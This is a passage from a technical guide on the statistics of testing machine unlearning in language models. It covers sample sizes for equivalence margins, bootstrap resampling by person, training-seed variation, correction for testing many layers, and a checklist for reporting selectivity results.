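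√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(7 − 9/60) / 60 = 0.044

The 90% interval now runs from a 2-point gain to a 12-point loss. It is about half as wide as before but still fails the test.

### How many items a 5-point margin needs

For the test against losses alone, the number of items is roughly

n = 6.18 v / (M − δ)²

M is the margin, δ is the true loss and v is the variance of the change on one item. With the factor 6.18, an intervention whose true loss is δ has an 80% chance of passing a test at the 5% level. For independent samples, v is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. For paired answers, v is approximately the share of items whose result changes in either direction. For the two-sided equivalence test with no true change, the factor is 8.56.

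| Design, with accuracy near 60% | Two-sided test, no true loss | Losses only, no true loss | Losses only, true loss of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples (items in each) | 1,640 | 1,190 | 3,320 |
| Paired, 20% of results change | 690 | 490 | 1,370 |
| Paired, 12% of results change | 410 | 300 | 820 |

The audit's 60 items are far too few in every row. The required number of items grows quickly as the true loss approaches the margin, as the last column shows. If the true loss equals the 5-point margin, no sample is large enough to show that it is smaller. A developer who suspects some damage has to justify a wider margin or collect much more data.

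These counts assume that the items are independent, but ten questions about the same person are not. With m questions per person and a correlation ρ between their results, the required count grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten questions and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 410 items become about 1,520 questions about 152 people. Adding people usually narrows the interval more than adding phrasings does.

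### Resampling by entity

There is no simple formula for the margin of error of a harmonic mean, but the tester can estimate it with a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw people at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each person drawn, take all their questions and the results from every model.
3. Recalculate removal, preservation and the combined score.
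4. Repeat several thousand times, and use the 5th and 95th percentiles as the 90% interval.

Taking all of a person's results together keeps the before and after answers paired. If each forget item has a retain partner, the tester draws the two together.

*PRISM* (2026), which tests activation interventions on models that call software tools, resamples in this way by family of items, with 19 families and 10,000 draws. That many draws removes almost all the random error from the resampling itself, but the interval is still based on 19 independent units.

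Resampling doesn't account for disagreement between judges. In *PRISM*, Claude and Grok both judged 952 of the responses and disagreed on 561 of them (59%). When judges score free text in a retain test, the tester should report how often they agree and check whether the conclusion holds under each judge's scores.

### Training seeds

The bootstrap describes uncertainty about the items but not about the training. Rerunning an unlearning method with a different random seed may do more or less damage. In Kaleem's three NPO runs on Qwen3, the largest forget-specific change was more than twice the smallest.

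Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A developer claiming that one released model is safe needs to test only that model, as thoroughly as possible, while a researcher claiming that a method is selective needs several runs. Suppose five runs lose 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 points on the retain set. The average loss is 5 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends 3.9 points either way. With only three runs, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 2.78 to 4.30. Hatami and colleagues used one fixed seed throughout. They averaged their single-category results over five forgotten categories, which measures variation between targets but not between training runs.

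### Correcting for many layers

When there is no real change, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20. If a tester runs it at 12 independent layers, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of layers, giving 0.05/12, or about 0.004. This correction is too strict when neighbouring layers have similar activations.

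A shuffle test accounts for the similarity between layers' results. For each person, the tester tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the before and after results, making the same swap at every layer. The tester then records the largest average change at any layer and repeats the procedure a thousand times. An average change in the original, unswapped results counts only if it exceeds 95% of these maximums.

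The correction applies to claims that something happened at one or more layers. It isn't needed for a claim that the intervention preserved the retain facts at every layer, because each layer has to pass its own equivalence test. An accidental pass at one layer can't make up for a failure at another, so the usual 5% threshold is enough for each test. But a sound intervention may fail at some layer by chance, so the claim needs more data.

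A tester who wants to report one layer should choose it using data other than the test data. Huang and colleagues instead report each method's highest test score at any layer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) takes a better approach, fixing the layers and the rule for selecting a component before testing them on 250 previously unused reading-comprehension questions.

Choosing an intervention causes the same problem as choosing a layer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) acknowledges that one of its interventions was selected and evaluated on the same benchmark, so its apparent advantage still needs confirmation on held-out data.

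### What each claim requires

The table ranks four claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Finding that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations differ. | More drift than a sham intervention causes, after correction for the number of layers | The sham, or an error such as inconsistent padding, causes as much drift |
| The change is specific to the domain. | A larger change in forget answers than in near retain and never-taught answers, on items matched for style and difficulty | The control items change as much, or the effect follows the style when the tester swaps it |
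| Linear access to the answers is gone. | Refitted answer probes equivalent to those on a never-taught reference, at every layer and relevant token, on new people | One refitted linear probe reliably beats the reference |
| The knowledge is removed and the retain domain is preserved. | All of the above, with output probabilities and relearning gains equivalent to the reference's, and retain losses below the margin | Relearning restores held-out facts, or one near retain group loses more than the margin |

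Nearly any change to the weights moves the activations a little, so the claim that activations differ is almost uninformative without a sham intervention for comparison.

Showing that an intervention is specific requires comparing changes in knowledge, which a drift ratio doesn't do. A broad range of control tasks strengthens a claim of specificity. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) tests the same interventions on word recall, language, deduction, general knowledge and multiplication, and measures changes in next-token predictions on ordinary text. Before the intervention, accuracy in its two response formats differed by at most 0.6 points, so unequal difficulty is unlikely to explain a difference between them after it.

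A linear probe's failure after the intervention is evidence that linear access is gone only where the probe worked on the original model. If a nonlinear probe still recovers the answers, the information has not been removed, though linear access to it can still be gone.

A claim of removal with preservation requires both the forget and retain results to pass. A developer can't offset a failure on the near retain set with a better result on the far set or with stronger forgetting.

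The audit supports less than you might expect from its score of 0.85. Forget accuracy fell by 42 points and near retain accuracy by 5, a difference of 37 points with a 95% interval of about 25 points either way. The interval excludes zero, so the intervention affected the forget answers more. Baseline accuracy was similar (62% and 60%), so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. If the never-taught controls changed little and the style checks found no confound, the tester could claim a domain-specific change. The tester can't claim that linear access is gone, because the gap to the reference could exceed 20 points. The strongest claim fails on both the forget and retain sides, and the tester hasn't yet tried relearning.

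### What to report

A report on a selectivity test should include:

- the exact claim, and whether it concerns one model or a method
- the intervention's settings, the rule for choosing the final version, and any measure that training optimised directly
- the number of people or events in each set, the questions and phrasings for each, and the accuracy of text-only baselines
- the tokens and layers probed, how the tester split the data, and whether the probes were refitted
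- real-task and control-task accuracy at every layer, for the original, altered and never-taught models
- the models' answers and the probabilities of the correct ones, in addition to the probe results
- removal and preservation as separate figures, with their formulas and reference points, before any combined score
- results for near, far, never-taught and mixed items, and for behaviours such as refusal
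- the equivalence margin, the reason for it and the date the tester fixed it
- intervals, with the unit of resampling and the number of independent units
- every training seed, including runs that failed to reach the operating point
- the number of layers, settings and scores tried, and the correction used
- relearning results on held-out facts, with the same training applied to the never-taught model
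- agreement between judges, if anyone scored free text
- any test that the model failed, even if the combined score was high
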